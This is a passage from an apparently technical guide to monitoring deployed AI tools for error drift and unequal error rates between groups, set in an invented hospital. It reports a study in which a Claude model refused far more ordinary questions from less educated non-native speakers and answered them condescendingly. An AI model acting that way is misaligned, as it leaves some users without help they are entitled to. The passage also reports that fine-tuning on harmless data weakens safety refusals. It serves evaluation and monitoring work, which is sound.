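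Hoeffding's inequality gives such a wide margin because it doesn't take into account that errors are rare. For 40 errors in 1,000 drafts, an exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 5.2%, only 1.2 points above the observed rate of 4%. Switching to a tighter formula can therefore lower the bound as much as hundreds of extra reviews would. Zhang and colleagues also use a tighter, betting-based bound for their own baseline.

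### An experiment with a language model

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model answering questions from medical and general benchmarks. Each step used 1 question with a known answer and 15 without. The known answers came from the benchmarks' answer keys, which stood in for human experts, and another language model supplied provisional answers to the other 15 questions. From step 200, the researchers introduced questions chosen because a larger model had got them wrong.

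The average risk passed the permitted limit at step 280. The prediction-powered method raised an alarm near step 500, compared with step 530 for a similar method that used only the known answers. The 15 extra questions at each step therefore shortened the wait modestly, from about 250 steps to 220.

The alarm came earlier when a better model supplied the provisional answers. Across the five models compared, its average time ranged from step 509 with the weakest to step 450 with GPT-4.1. In a separate test on images, giving an inaccurate model a fixed weight could make the alarm later than using expert labels alone. Adjusting the weight prevented most of this delay.

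Detection would take longer at the hospital, because the experiment allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm and its difficult questions caused a much larger decline than a rise in discharge errors from 4% to 7%. But the 220 steps used only 220 known answers, which is slightly more expert work than the hospital's monthly sample.

### Giving more weight to recent data

Part of the delay in the experiment came from defining risk as the average since the start. The harder questions began at step 200, but the average didn't pass the limit until step 280 because it still included the 200 easier steps. Even knowing the quality of every answer would not have justified an alarm before then.

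The delay grows as good results accumulate. Suppose the hospital's error rate is 4% for a year and then jumps to 8%. If it allows a rise of 2 points, the average since launch must exceed 6%. After $m$ months at the higher rate, the average is

$$\frac{12 \times 4 + m \times 8}{12 + m}$$

which exceeds 6% only after more than twelve further months. A fault that lasted three months and then disappeared might never raise an alarm, even though it affected thousands of drafts.

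A run of good months can also delay detection in the simple betting test. After six months at 4%, the gambler's money would have shrunk to about 0.0002 units. If the rate then rose to 7%, the money would take about 15 months to reach 20, compared with four months from a fresh start. More careful versions reduce the loss by betting little or nothing while results look good. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to test whether the risk has exceeded its limit at any single time, so a bad month still counts as a violation after a good first year.

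CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is an older method that limits the effect of past success. Each month the hospital would add the number of errors above a reference value, and reset the total to zero whenever it became negative:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 11)$$

In this formula, $x_t$ is the number of errors clinicians find in 200 drafts. The 11 is halfway between the 8 errors expected at an error rate of 4% and the 14 expected at 7%. Suppose clinicians find 13 errors in each of four consecutive months. Each month falls short of the 14 errors that would trigger extra reviews, but the total rises from 2 to 4, 6 and then 8. With an alarm level of 8, the hospital would act in the fourth month. If the error rate stayed at 4%, chance alone would seldom push the total that high.

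A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, so users normally set its threshold to give a chosen average time between false alarms. E-detectors use the betting approach to control the same average, by combining tests that start at different times. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) compared an e-detector with a method based on repeated confidence intervals. In simulated data whose average rose by one standard deviation, the e-detector took an average of 17.3 steps to detect the change, and the other method took 28.5. For a yes-or-no error, a rise from 4% to 7% is only about 0.15 standard deviations per draft, so the hospital should expect a much longer wait.

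| Method | Data it uses | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average since launch | All results, equally weighted | Can guarantee a limit on false alarms over the tool's whole life | A good history delays alarms |
| Sliding window | Only the latest results | Reacts quickly to a large change | May miss a small one |
| Exponentially weighted average | All results, with older ones counting less | Forgets gradually | The deployer must choose how fast it forgets |
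| CUSUM | Excess errors since the last reset | Adds up small, lasting rises | Needs a reference value and a tested threshold |
| E-detector | Bets that start at different times | Controls false alarms with few assumptions | Typically tolerates occasional false alarms over a long life |

In simulations, *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (2025) found that limiting a detector to recent data made it much faster when it succeeded, but it missed more of the weakest changes. It is also hard to know in advance how long the window of recent data should be. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes running several window lengths in parallel or combining them.

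Thresholds need testing on stable data. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses windows of 10 to 30 turns of conversation and chooses the most sensitive threshold that keeps false alarms on stable streams within a set limit. A threshold chosen this way may still miss real changes. Li calibrated Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, on 60 stable streams. It kept false alarms to 8% on one dataset but detected the real change of judge version in only 8% of runs, while the anytime-valid test detected it in nearly all of them.

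For the hospital, a CUSUM chart of clinicians' findings would be a practical main alarm, since staff can calculate it by hand and it doesn't depend on a judge. The hospital could also monitor a one-month window to detect sudden failures. Each extra alarm adds to the risk of a false alarm, so the hospital should set the thresholds together. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, it could allow 3% for the CUSUM chart and 2% for the window.

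## Checking whether errors are growing for particular groups

The hospital's alarms all follow the overall error rate, which can hide a large rise in a small group. Suppose 10% of the invented hospital's patients need an interpreter, so 400 of its 4,000 monthly drafts are about them. At launch, 4% of drafts contain a significant error, both for these patients and for everyone else. The rate for patients who need an interpreter then doubles to 8%, while the rate for the other 90% stays the same. The overall rate becomes

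$$0.9 \times 4\% + 0.1 \times 8\% = 4.4\%$$

The monthly sample of 200 would contain about 9 errors instead of 8, so the alarms would rarely go off. But 32 patients in the group would have a faulty draft each month, up from 16.

Fairness drift is a change over time in the gap between groups in how well the system performs. If $E_{g,t}$ is the group's error rate in month $t$ and $E_{r,t}$ is the rate for everyone else, the gap is

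$$G_t = E_{g,t} - E_{r,t}$$

and the drift since launch is $G_t - G_0$, which is 4 percentage points here. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, asked when such a change should lead a hospital to pause a tool, and left the question open.

### Choosing what to compare

Most formal measures of fairness come from models that make yes-or-no predictions. A tool that writes text can fail in more ways.

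| Measure | What the hospital would compare between groups |
|---|---|
| Serious errors | Share of drafts with an error that could seriously harm the patient |
| Omissions | Share of the facts on the reviewers' checklist that are missing |
| Refusals | Share of requests that get no usable answer |
| Tone | Share of drafts with blaming, condescending or stereotyped wording |
| Calibration | How often the statements that the tool presents as certain are right |

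Reviewers can record several kinds of problem at once. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians marked whether each AI-written note contained accidental inclusions, omissions, invented statements or biased language.

Counting factual errors does not show whether a system refuses some groups more often or answers them condescendingly. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested models that are now long out of date, but it found both problems in a Claude model. That model refused almost 11% of questions when the user was described as a less educated, non-native speaker of English, while GPT-4 refused 0.03%. The Claude model's replies to less educated users were also often condescending, and some imitated broken English.

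Calibration can also differ between groups. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* added details such as a patient's demographic group to requests about dental X-rays. GPT-5.4's stated confidence changed in 45.6% of comparisons, though its diagnosis changed in only 7.4%. Its confidence therefore depended on the wording of the request, but finding a calibration gap would also require comparing that confidence with how often the model was right in each group.

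Choosing among measures is a value judgement. Suppose older patients take ten medicines on average, younger patients take five, and the drafting tool leaves out 1% of medicines in both groups. About 10% of older patients would then have a medicine missing from their summary, compared with 5% of younger ones. Both comparisons are correct, so the hospital has to decide whether it owes patients equal accuracy per medicine or an equal chance of a complete list.

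The same problem arises with predictions. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, note that the most studied fairness criteria can't all be met at once under realistic conditions, and *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* says that selecting one over another is a policy choice. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that no general-purpose model can be fair across all contexts, because different uses and populations call for different standards. A provider's general bias tests therefore can't establish whether a model is fair in a particular hospital.

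Sometimes a model should treat groups differently. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US conscription law, which applies to men and not women, so a correct answer has to distinguish between them. A discharge summary should likewise warn about a drug's risks in pregnancy only if the patient could become pregnant.

The choice may need to be revisited when norms change, as when the benefits agency decided that accurate letters must also be easy to understand. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) recommends recalculating fairness measures on a schedule, partly because social norms shift. The hospital can recalculate past gaps under a new standard only if it has kept the reviewers' detailed findings as well as the monthly totals.

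Before it sees the results, the hospital should decide how large a gap between groups it will accept, as *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends. It should also decide whether to measure the gap as a difference or a ratio. If severe errors occur in 0.5% of drafts for one group and 1.5% for another, the difference is one percentage point, but the second group's risk is three times as high.

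### Fairness drift in surgical predictions

The most detailed evidence on fairness drift comes from hospitals for US military veterans. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1,739,666 surgical cases from 2013 to 2023. They trained models on the 2013 cases to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. The models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and did not use race as an input. The researchers then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, grouping patients by self-reported race and sex.

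The researchers compared two versions of each model. They left one unchanged and recalibrated the other when a drift detector found that the model's predicted risks had become less accurate for patients as a whole. They updated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

| Gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
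| Mortality, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Widened | Still widened, though accuracy improved for both groups |
| Readmission, accuracy by race | Stable | Stable |
| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stable, and larger in later years than without updates |

Updating the models for overall performance thus restored fairness in one case and undid an apparent improvement in another. The calibration gap in the pneumonia model had narrowed only because its predictions had become worse for men. The updates then helped men more than women, so the gap was larger than it would have been without the updates. A hospital that looked only at the gap would have preferred the model without updates, even though its predictions were worse for men. Each group's error rate should therefore be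 reported alongside the gap.

The measures also conflicted from the start. In the 2013 test data, the readmission model was about 10 percentage points more accurate for women than for men. But among patients who did return to hospital, it had flagged a smaller share of women than of men, by about 14 points.

Davis and colleagues think the uneven effect of the pneumonia updates probably reflects group size, since men accounted for 91% of cases. The study was exploratory, and they didn't correct for their many comparisons, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. Even with 1.7 million cases, they had too few patients each quarter to compare racial groups other than Black and White.

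The sizes of these gaps don't apply to language models, because a drafting tool has no risk threshold and the hospital doesn't recalibrate it. But the majority probably influences corrections to these tools too. If staff adjust the tool's instructions until the overall error rate falls, they are mostly fitting them to the other 90% of patients. For example, an instruction to shorten the section on communication might improve most drafts but remove the note that a patient needs an interpreter. Staff should therefore compare groups both before and after they release a correction.

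### How many reviews a comparison needs

To detect the doubled error rate, clinicians have to review enough drafts from each group. *Statistical primer* gives a formula for comparing two proportions, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with the same number of cases in each group:

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}}{p_1-p_2}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. For the usual 5% significance level, $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.842. With rates of 4% and 8%, the formula gives about 550 reviews per group.

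A random monthly sample of 200 drafts contains about 20 from patients who need an interpreter, so collecting 550 of theirs would take more than two years. By then the group would have had about 440 extra faulty drafts. If clinicians instead reviewed 100 of the group's drafts a month, they would need less than six months.

The hospital can save some time by comparing the small group with all its other reviews, not just an equal number of them. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing* uses a formula that allows for unequal groups.

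| Monthly reviews in the group | Monthly reviews of other patients | Reviews needed from the group | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 380 | 19 months |
| 100 | 100 | 550 | 5.5 months |
| 100 | 180 | 470 | Under 5 months |

The second option needs no extra reviews, but it makes the estimate of the overall error rate less precise, raising the standard error from 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Staff must also weight the results, because the group makes up half of the reviews but a tenth of the patients. The third option avoids this loss of precision but requires 80 more reviews a month, which take 20 hours of clinicians' time.

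These figures apply to showing that a gap exists now. To show that the gap has grown by 4 points since launch, the hospital would need about 930 reviews per group in each period, because the gap at launch is also uncertain. Few hospitals could collect that many. A more realistic plan is to review extra drafts from a few important groups at launch to get at least a rough baseline for each.

An LLM judge could grade every draft in the group, but it may make different mistakes on those drafts than on others, so the hospital would have to correct its grades using expert reviews from the same group. Hospitals can also pool their reviews, and *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this as necessary where one institution has too few patients. Five similar hospitals could together supply 100 reviews a month from the group if they use the same model version and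 similar instructions.

Testing many groups raises the risk of a false alarm, as does testing every month. If ten groups were each tested at the 5% level and there were no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%.

The opposite mistake is to treat an undetected gap as proof of equality. Roy and colleagues point out that a test may find no gap because none exists, because it examined the wrong features or because the group was too small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted the same gap in simulated groups of different sizes. Its method confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs with 5 people and about 95% with 120. The paper recommends reporting a failure to detect a gap as unresolved, along with the group's size and the smallest gap the test could have detected.

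### Paired inputs

The hospital can test for some differences between groups without waiting for new patients. In a paired-input test, the system receives two inputs that differ only in a group marker, such as a name, the patient's sex or a line about needing an interpreter. The hospital could make two versions of each of the 150 cases in its reference set and compare the drafts. It would first remove cases in which the marker should affect the draft, such as a pregnancy when the marker is sex. Such tests have found gender differences in summaries of social care records.

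*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* explains that the design is appealing because it can show that the changed marker caused a difference between the diagnoses in a pair, although not why. It can show this only if the model would otherwise have given the same answer twice, and often it wouldn't. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) reran a clinical agent on identical cases, and its decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

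Harmless rewording also changes a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that changing the patient's gender altered 14.9% of a model's answers to medical questions, while paraphrasing a sentence altered 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant. When they applied this kind of baseline to an earlier study of patient gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method can detect real effects, since it did find gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

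A test should therefore count the direction of the changes as well as their number. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no outcome, the expected share of pairs that differ is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_1 + f_2) + \delta^2$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the shares that differ when each version is simply rerun, and $\delta$ is the effect of the marker on the probability of the outcome. Suppose the tool leaves out a warning in 30% of drafts for one version and 40% for the other. Reruns of the two versions differ 42% and 48% of the time, an average of 45%. The pairs differ 46% of the time, so an effect of 10 percentage points has almost disappeared into the noise. The direction is much clearer. Among 300 pairs, only the second draft would lack the warning in about 84, and only the first would in about 54. An imbalance that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

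Results from paired tests vary with the groups and decisions tested. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations. None of the 1,386 comparisons in its larger study remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and differences in pain ratings were within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker because the smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

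By contrast, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues in which nine models gave advice on 1,000 emergency cases. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for patients labelled LGBTQIA+ as for other groups. Random variation can't plausibly explain such a large difference in one direction. The two findings are compatible because they concern different decisions and largely different groups. Together, they show that a good result on race and pain doesn't extend to every group and task.

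The choice of marker also affects the results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice, indicating race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or explicit labels. In legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users with some markers and to do the opposite with others. Young and Matthews recommend using several names per group, so that the effect of one unusual name isn't mistaken for the effect of race. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, included a useful control, replacing each name with another from the same gender and race.

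The hospital can rerun its pairs after every update and compare the results with those at launch, because results for one configuration may not hold for another. In Young and Matthews's work, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose for the same reference patients ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

Real groups differ in more than the marker that a paired test changes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that AI note-taking tools copied interpreters' mistakes into the notes of simulated English and Spanish appointments. *Beyond Time Saved* cites an evaluation in which four speech recognition systems all performed worse for Black patients than for White patients in home care. The invented hospital could add "needs an interpreter" to an accurate record and find no change in the draft, even though real patients who need interpreters were getting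 worse summaries because their records already contained errors. Paired tests measure only how the tool responds to a marker, so the hospital would also have to review real drafts to find out how well the whole process serves the group.

### Repeated tests on fresh material

A fixed set of pairs can also become out of date, and if it is public, a model may eventually learn it. Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *GPF-LIVENEWS*, instead built their tests from new BBC and Reuters stories. They asked models seven types of question about each story, such as how it affected the user, who claimed to be a Muslim, a student or a member of one of 40 other groups. Each story therefore produced 294 prompts per model. Software then measured how much the wording and emotional tone of the answers differed between groups.

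The pilot covered 23 models and 12 monitoring runs, using four batches of news. Answers varied most when users asked which actions or policies would affect their lives. Tone varied by similar amounts across all question types. Some models' scores hardly changed between batches, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's changed considerably.

These scores measure how much answers vary, not whether they cause harm. A student and a retired person should get different answers about a story on pensions, and identical answers could all be poor. The pilot had no human raters or real users, and beginning a prompt with "I am" and an identity may itself lead the model to tailor its answer. The main analysis compared the wording of answers, so it could count two answers with the same meaning as different. Haque and colleagues present the scores as a way to choose answers for human review.

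Fresh material also makes changes harder to interpret, because a rise in scores next month may come from a change in either the model or the news. A deployer can tell which by running a fixed set of pairs alongside the new ones. If only the scores on new material rise, the material is the more likely cause.

The hospital could easily adapt this method from political news to its own work. Each month, it could take 20 recent records, remove identifying details and make paired versions of each. Using its own records makes sense because *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) found that fairness risks varied more between sets of prompts than between models. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) also found that contrived bias tests were no better than chance at picking the model that was least biased in more realistic use.

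### Missing group data, overlapping groups and privacy

Checking for errors by group requires knowing who belongs to each group. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked the health records of 5.86 million US patients to census data. Race and ethnicity were missing from 19.3% of the records and disagreed with the census for another 8.0%. Disagreement was most common for some of the smallest groups, including Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, whose recorded rate of type 2 diabetes changed by 24% depending on the data used. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compared records with parents' reports and found that one health system had recorded the wrong race for as many as one in five children.

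Recording patients in the wrong group makes gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose 80 of the 400 patients recorded as needing an interpreter don't need one, and 80 who do are recorded with everyone else. The measured error rates would be 7.2% and 4.1%, so a true gap of 4 percentage points would look like 3.1. Detecting the gap would take about 860 reviews per group instead of 550. The hospital should also report results separately for patients whose group is unknown, since leaving them out could hide a problem.

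A change in how race and ethnicity are recorded can look like fairness drift. US federal standards combined the questions on race and ethnicity in 2024, and health systems adopt such changes at different times. If a new admission form moves patients from one category to another, the gap between groups may change even though every draft is as good as before. The hospital should note the date of the new form and, where possible, calculate the gap with both the old and new categories for a few months.

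Groups also overlap, and checking one characteristic at a time can miss a problem. Suppose the error rate is 8% for older women and younger men but 4% for older men and younger women. If the four groups are the same size, the error rate is 6% for women, men, older patients and younger patients. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 groups, so a monthly sample of 200 reviews would average only about six per group. The hospital should choose a few combinations in advance, based on known inequalities and conversations with patients and staff.

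More detailed data would help, but it puts patients' privacy at risk. Even a report without names could identify someone if it shows an error in the draft about the only patient on a ward who needed an interpreter. Estimating race from names and addresses avoids asking patients, but it introduces other errors. Ouyang and colleagues note that the surname tables commonly used for this still combine Asian and Pacific Islander patients into one group.

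The hospital can start with information it already needs for care, such as whether a patient needs an interpreter. If it asks for more, it should explain why, let patients decline and store the answers separately from the drafts. It could link the answers to the drafts using the method in Ouyang and colleagues' study, where the Census Bureau replaced names, addresses and Social Security numbers with anonymous keys and the researchers worked only with those keys. Reviewers at the hospital could then grade drafts without seeing the group data, while an analyst with access to the keys reports totals only for groups large enough to protect individuals.

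Some groups will remain too small for these comparisons. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests combining them with similar groups or examining how the system reaches its results. Staff at the invented hospital could do the second by following a few interpreted appointments from the conversation to the signed summary. If they find that the interpreter's corrections never reach the record, they can fix the fault without waiting for 550 reviews.

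## Choosing, testing and reversing a correction

The hospital's checks can show that errors have risen, overall or for one group, without showing why. Staff who choose a remedy before they know the cause may fail to fix it and add new errors. Guan and colleagues compare this to treating a patient without a diagnosis.

### Finding the cause

Suppose the error rate has risen from 4% at launch to 7%. Since launch, the provider has updated the model and the patients' records have changed. To separate these causes, hospital staff can take 500 records from the launch period and 500 recent ones, and have both the old and new versions of the tool summarize each record. Clinicians then grade the summaries without knowing which version wrote them.

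| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Old records | 4.0% (20 faulty drafts) | 4.2% (21) |
| New records | 6.8% (34) | 7.0% (35) |

Switching from the old records to the new ones raises the error rate by 2.8 percentage points with either version of the model, while switching from the old version to the new one raises it by only 0.2 points with either set of records. The change in records is therefore the main cause, and going back to the old model would prevent only about one faulty draft in every 500 drafts. If the old version had made errors in only 4.1% of its drafts from the new records, the cause would be the combination of the new version and the new records. For example, the updated model might be mishandling a new note template.

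Grading 2,000 drafts takes about 500 hours of clinicians' time, and even then the 2.8-point gap is only about twice its standard error. An LLM judge can do most of the grading if clinicians check a random sample of its verdicts. The comparison also needs a working copy of the old version. If the provider has retired it, the hospital still has the drafts it saved at launch but can't test the old version on the new records.

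A change in inputs can itself have several causes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a fall in performance into one part due to different cases and another due to different right answers. At the hospital, clinicians could grade the old version's drafts of the 500 new records twice, by the guidelines in force at launch and by the current ones. If they find 22 errors by the old guidelines (4.4%) and 34 by the new ones (6.8%), then in percentage points

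$$\underbrace{6.8-4.0}_{\text{total rise}} = \underbrace{(4.4-4.0)}_{\text{different patients}} + \underbrace{(6.8-4.4)}_{\text{changed guidelines}}$$

Changed guidelines account for 2.4 of the 2.8 points, so current documents should help more than a better model.

A recording fault can look exactly like a change in the patients. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will leave. Recorded listening falls if customers listen less, but also if a broken link between two tables enters zeros for customers who listen as much as ever. The researchers tried a method that assumes the customers have changed. When the customers had changed, the method's estimate of the model's performance (on a scale from 0 to 1) was wrong by 0.01. When the link had broken, the estimate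 was wrong by 0.16, which was worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that performance had not changed.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the suspected fault on cases with known answers. If the IT team has moved allergies to a separate screen, hospital staff could delete the allergies from those cases' records, rerun the tool and count the extra errors. That count is an estimate of how many errors reconnecting the screen would prevent.

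### The available corrections

Kellogg and colleagues note that better instructions, tools or retrieved documents can often solve a problem before anyone modifies the model. Similarly, Guan and colleagues review studies of older risk scores in which simply recalibrating the predictions often worked as well as more complex updates.

| Correction | What it can repair | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
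| Limit or suspend use | Harm from a fault that staff have not yet fixed | Staff must do the work by hand, and they make errors too |
| Edit instructions | Missing sections, wrong format, unwanted guesses | Other drafts that follow the same instructions |
| Refresh documents | Outdated rules and facts | Search results, if old and new rules are both in the store |
| Filter inputs | Records that trigger a known fault | Drafts that needed the removed text |
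| Retrain users | Terse notes, careless checking | Little, but it takes staff time |
| Change model | Weak summarising or reasoning | Cases the old model handled correctly |
| Edit stored facts | A few outdated facts in the weights | General ability |
| Fine-tune | Persistent faults of style, format or knowledge | Earlier abilities and safety behaviour |
| Adapt continuously | Gradual change | Accuracy, if the tool learns from its own errors |

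### Corrections that leave the model alone

The hospital could suspend the tool only for the 200 heart surgery patients a month and keep using it for everyone else. Those patients' doctors would then write the summaries by hand, which is not necessarily safer. In the emergency department audit described earlier, doctors who wrote notes unaided often left out the same items as the AI.

Instructions are quick to edit, but one line can affect every draft. In April 2026, a line in Claude Code's instructions limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final replies (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic says the line hurt code quality when combined with other changes to the instructions, so testing it alone might have missed the harm. If the hospital tells its tool to leave a drug's stopping date blank unless the record states it, staff should check that the tool doesn't start omitting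 other dates.

The diagnosis points most clearly to the document store. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, a single outdated document overturned many correct answers, so the hospital should remove the old heart surgery guideline from the searchable store when it adds the new one, and keep only an archived copy.

Filters suit faults with a recognisable trigger. In a hypothetical example from Kellogg and colleagues, a rare word fragment repeated many times in one patient's notes causes biased language in the summary. After simulations confirm the problem, the institution adds a filter for every summarising tool. A real filter could also remove text that matters, such as an unusual drug name.

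When the problem is how people use the tool, Kellogg and colleagues suggest user training or a better interface. Doctors whose notes have become too terse may need to see which details the tool can't supply. The paper has no data on how well such training works, so the hospital should compare errors in signed summaries before and after the training.

### Changing the model

A model that is better on average can still be worse on particular cases. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave two pairs of small open-weight models the same 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but it was reliably worse on 10.3% of the questions and reliably better on 11.0%. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but lost ground in law, which would matter to a law firm that chose it for its average score. The evidence for Qwen's losses is weaker, because randomly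 swapping the version labels could produce as many losses.

Format changes can also break connected software. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* found that one Claude model wrapped its output in extra data and another wrote code in JavaScript instead of Python.

Keeping both versions and sending risky cases to the old one might avoid some of these losses, but it had limited success when Sheng and Lu (2026) tested it on small open-weight models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They looked for signals that an update would turn a right answer into a wrong one, and found none that worked best everywhere. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparisons of the two models' probabilities helped more often with code and harder mathematics. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model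 produced a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they discuss, where it added 1.8 points on 164 programming problems, or about three problems.

### Editing facts and fine-tuning

A deployer that holds the weights can try to edit individual facts in them, but older editing methods can badly damage the model. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical knowledge editing, 50 edits with a method called MEMIT cut a model's score on a test of common sense from 79.2 to 26.2. After 100 edits with a newer method, AlphaEdit, the score was still 78.5. That is encouraging, but a document store is still easier to inspect and correct than altered weights.

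Fine-tuning changes the weights more broadly, and a model can lose earlier abilities as it learns new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers disagree about how much the type of training contributes to it. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers, while reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and rewards the good ones. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting in both Llama and Qwen models. They attribute this to training on the model's own answers.

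Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that harsh training settings cause much of the forgetting. They compared two settings for training a small Qwen model to use software tools. With the gentler setting, which had a lower learning rate (smaller changes to the weights at each step) and smaller batches of examples, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities. They also reran one of the earlier comparisons and found a setting at which supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task, with almost no forgetting.

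The dispute is not over. *RL's Razor* (2025) had already tried dozens of models with varied settings and still found that reinforcement learning forgot less, especially in mathematics. A deployer can act without settling it, because both sides' results support measuring old abilities as well as new ones. One rule from Joshi and colleagues is to choose the settings $\lambda$ that give the largest gain on the new task while limiting the loss on old ones:

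$$\max_{\lambda}\ \Delta_{\text{new}}(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\Delta_{\text{old}}(\lambda) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{old}}$ are the changes in accuracy on new and old tasks, and $\epsilon$ is the largest loss the deployer will accept. For most of their comparisons, the researchers instead maximised the sum of the two changes. Under that rule, a gain of 6 points on new tasks with a loss of 5 on old ones scores the same as a gain of 1 with no loss, though few hospitals would consider the two equally good.

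Mixing earlier training data with the new examples also greatly reduces forgetting, according to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026). A hospital rarely has the earlier training data, but a language model can generate similar text.

### Weaker safety behaviour after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can weaken its refusal of harmful requests. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on ordinary material such as mathematics, code, medicine and law, producing 16 fine-tuned models. Fifteen refused fewer harmful requests than before. The average refusal rate fell by 16 and 24 points in the two models trained on medical material, and by 28 and 36 points in the two trained on legal material.

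Tests of professional skill can miss a loss of safety. The researchers also fine-tuned a clinical assistant on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. Its medical exam score held steady, but its refusal rate on one safety test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. General safety tests can miss problems too. A loan assistant's refusal rate fell by only 4 points on such tests, but its answers to hostile questions about fair lending cited a characteristic such as sex or religion 96% of the time, up from 67%. Tests can also give conflicting results. One medical model refused 79.5% of the requests on one benchmark and 22.1% on another.

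Some repairs to fine-tuned models overshoot. One method raised a model's refusal rate to 96.7%, when it had been 80.3% before any fine-tuning. That rate doesn't distinguish right refusals from wrong ones, and a drafting tool that refuses to summarise an overdose is useless to a family doctor. Another repair reduced a model's mathematics score to zero. The best repair of a legal model, however, raised both its refusal rate and its score on professional law. Seth and colleagues, who ran these tests, work for the company that makes the repair software. They ran each test only once, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

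*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) found much smaller effects in models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters. After fine-tuning for healthcare, law or finance, the share of harmful requests that the safety-trained models complied with rose by 3.3 percentage points on average. None of the three protective methods helped, and mixing in safety examples made results worse by 9.6 points on average. An earlier version of the scoring exaggerated one model's failures several-fold because it recognized refusal phrases such as "I can't" only with a straight apostrophe, and the model used a curly one.

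The two studies used different models, training data and safety tests, so a hospital cannot adopt the figures from either. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning improved safety in one family of models and worsened it in three others. A deployer has to test its own fine-tuned model with requests that fit its work, and read some of the answers as well as count refusals.

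### Learning from live data

Some systems keep learning from new cases or users' feedback after launch. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which repeated updates could increase a clinical model's false positives while its AUROC looked stable. Retraining on the full history was safer than updating on recent data alone.

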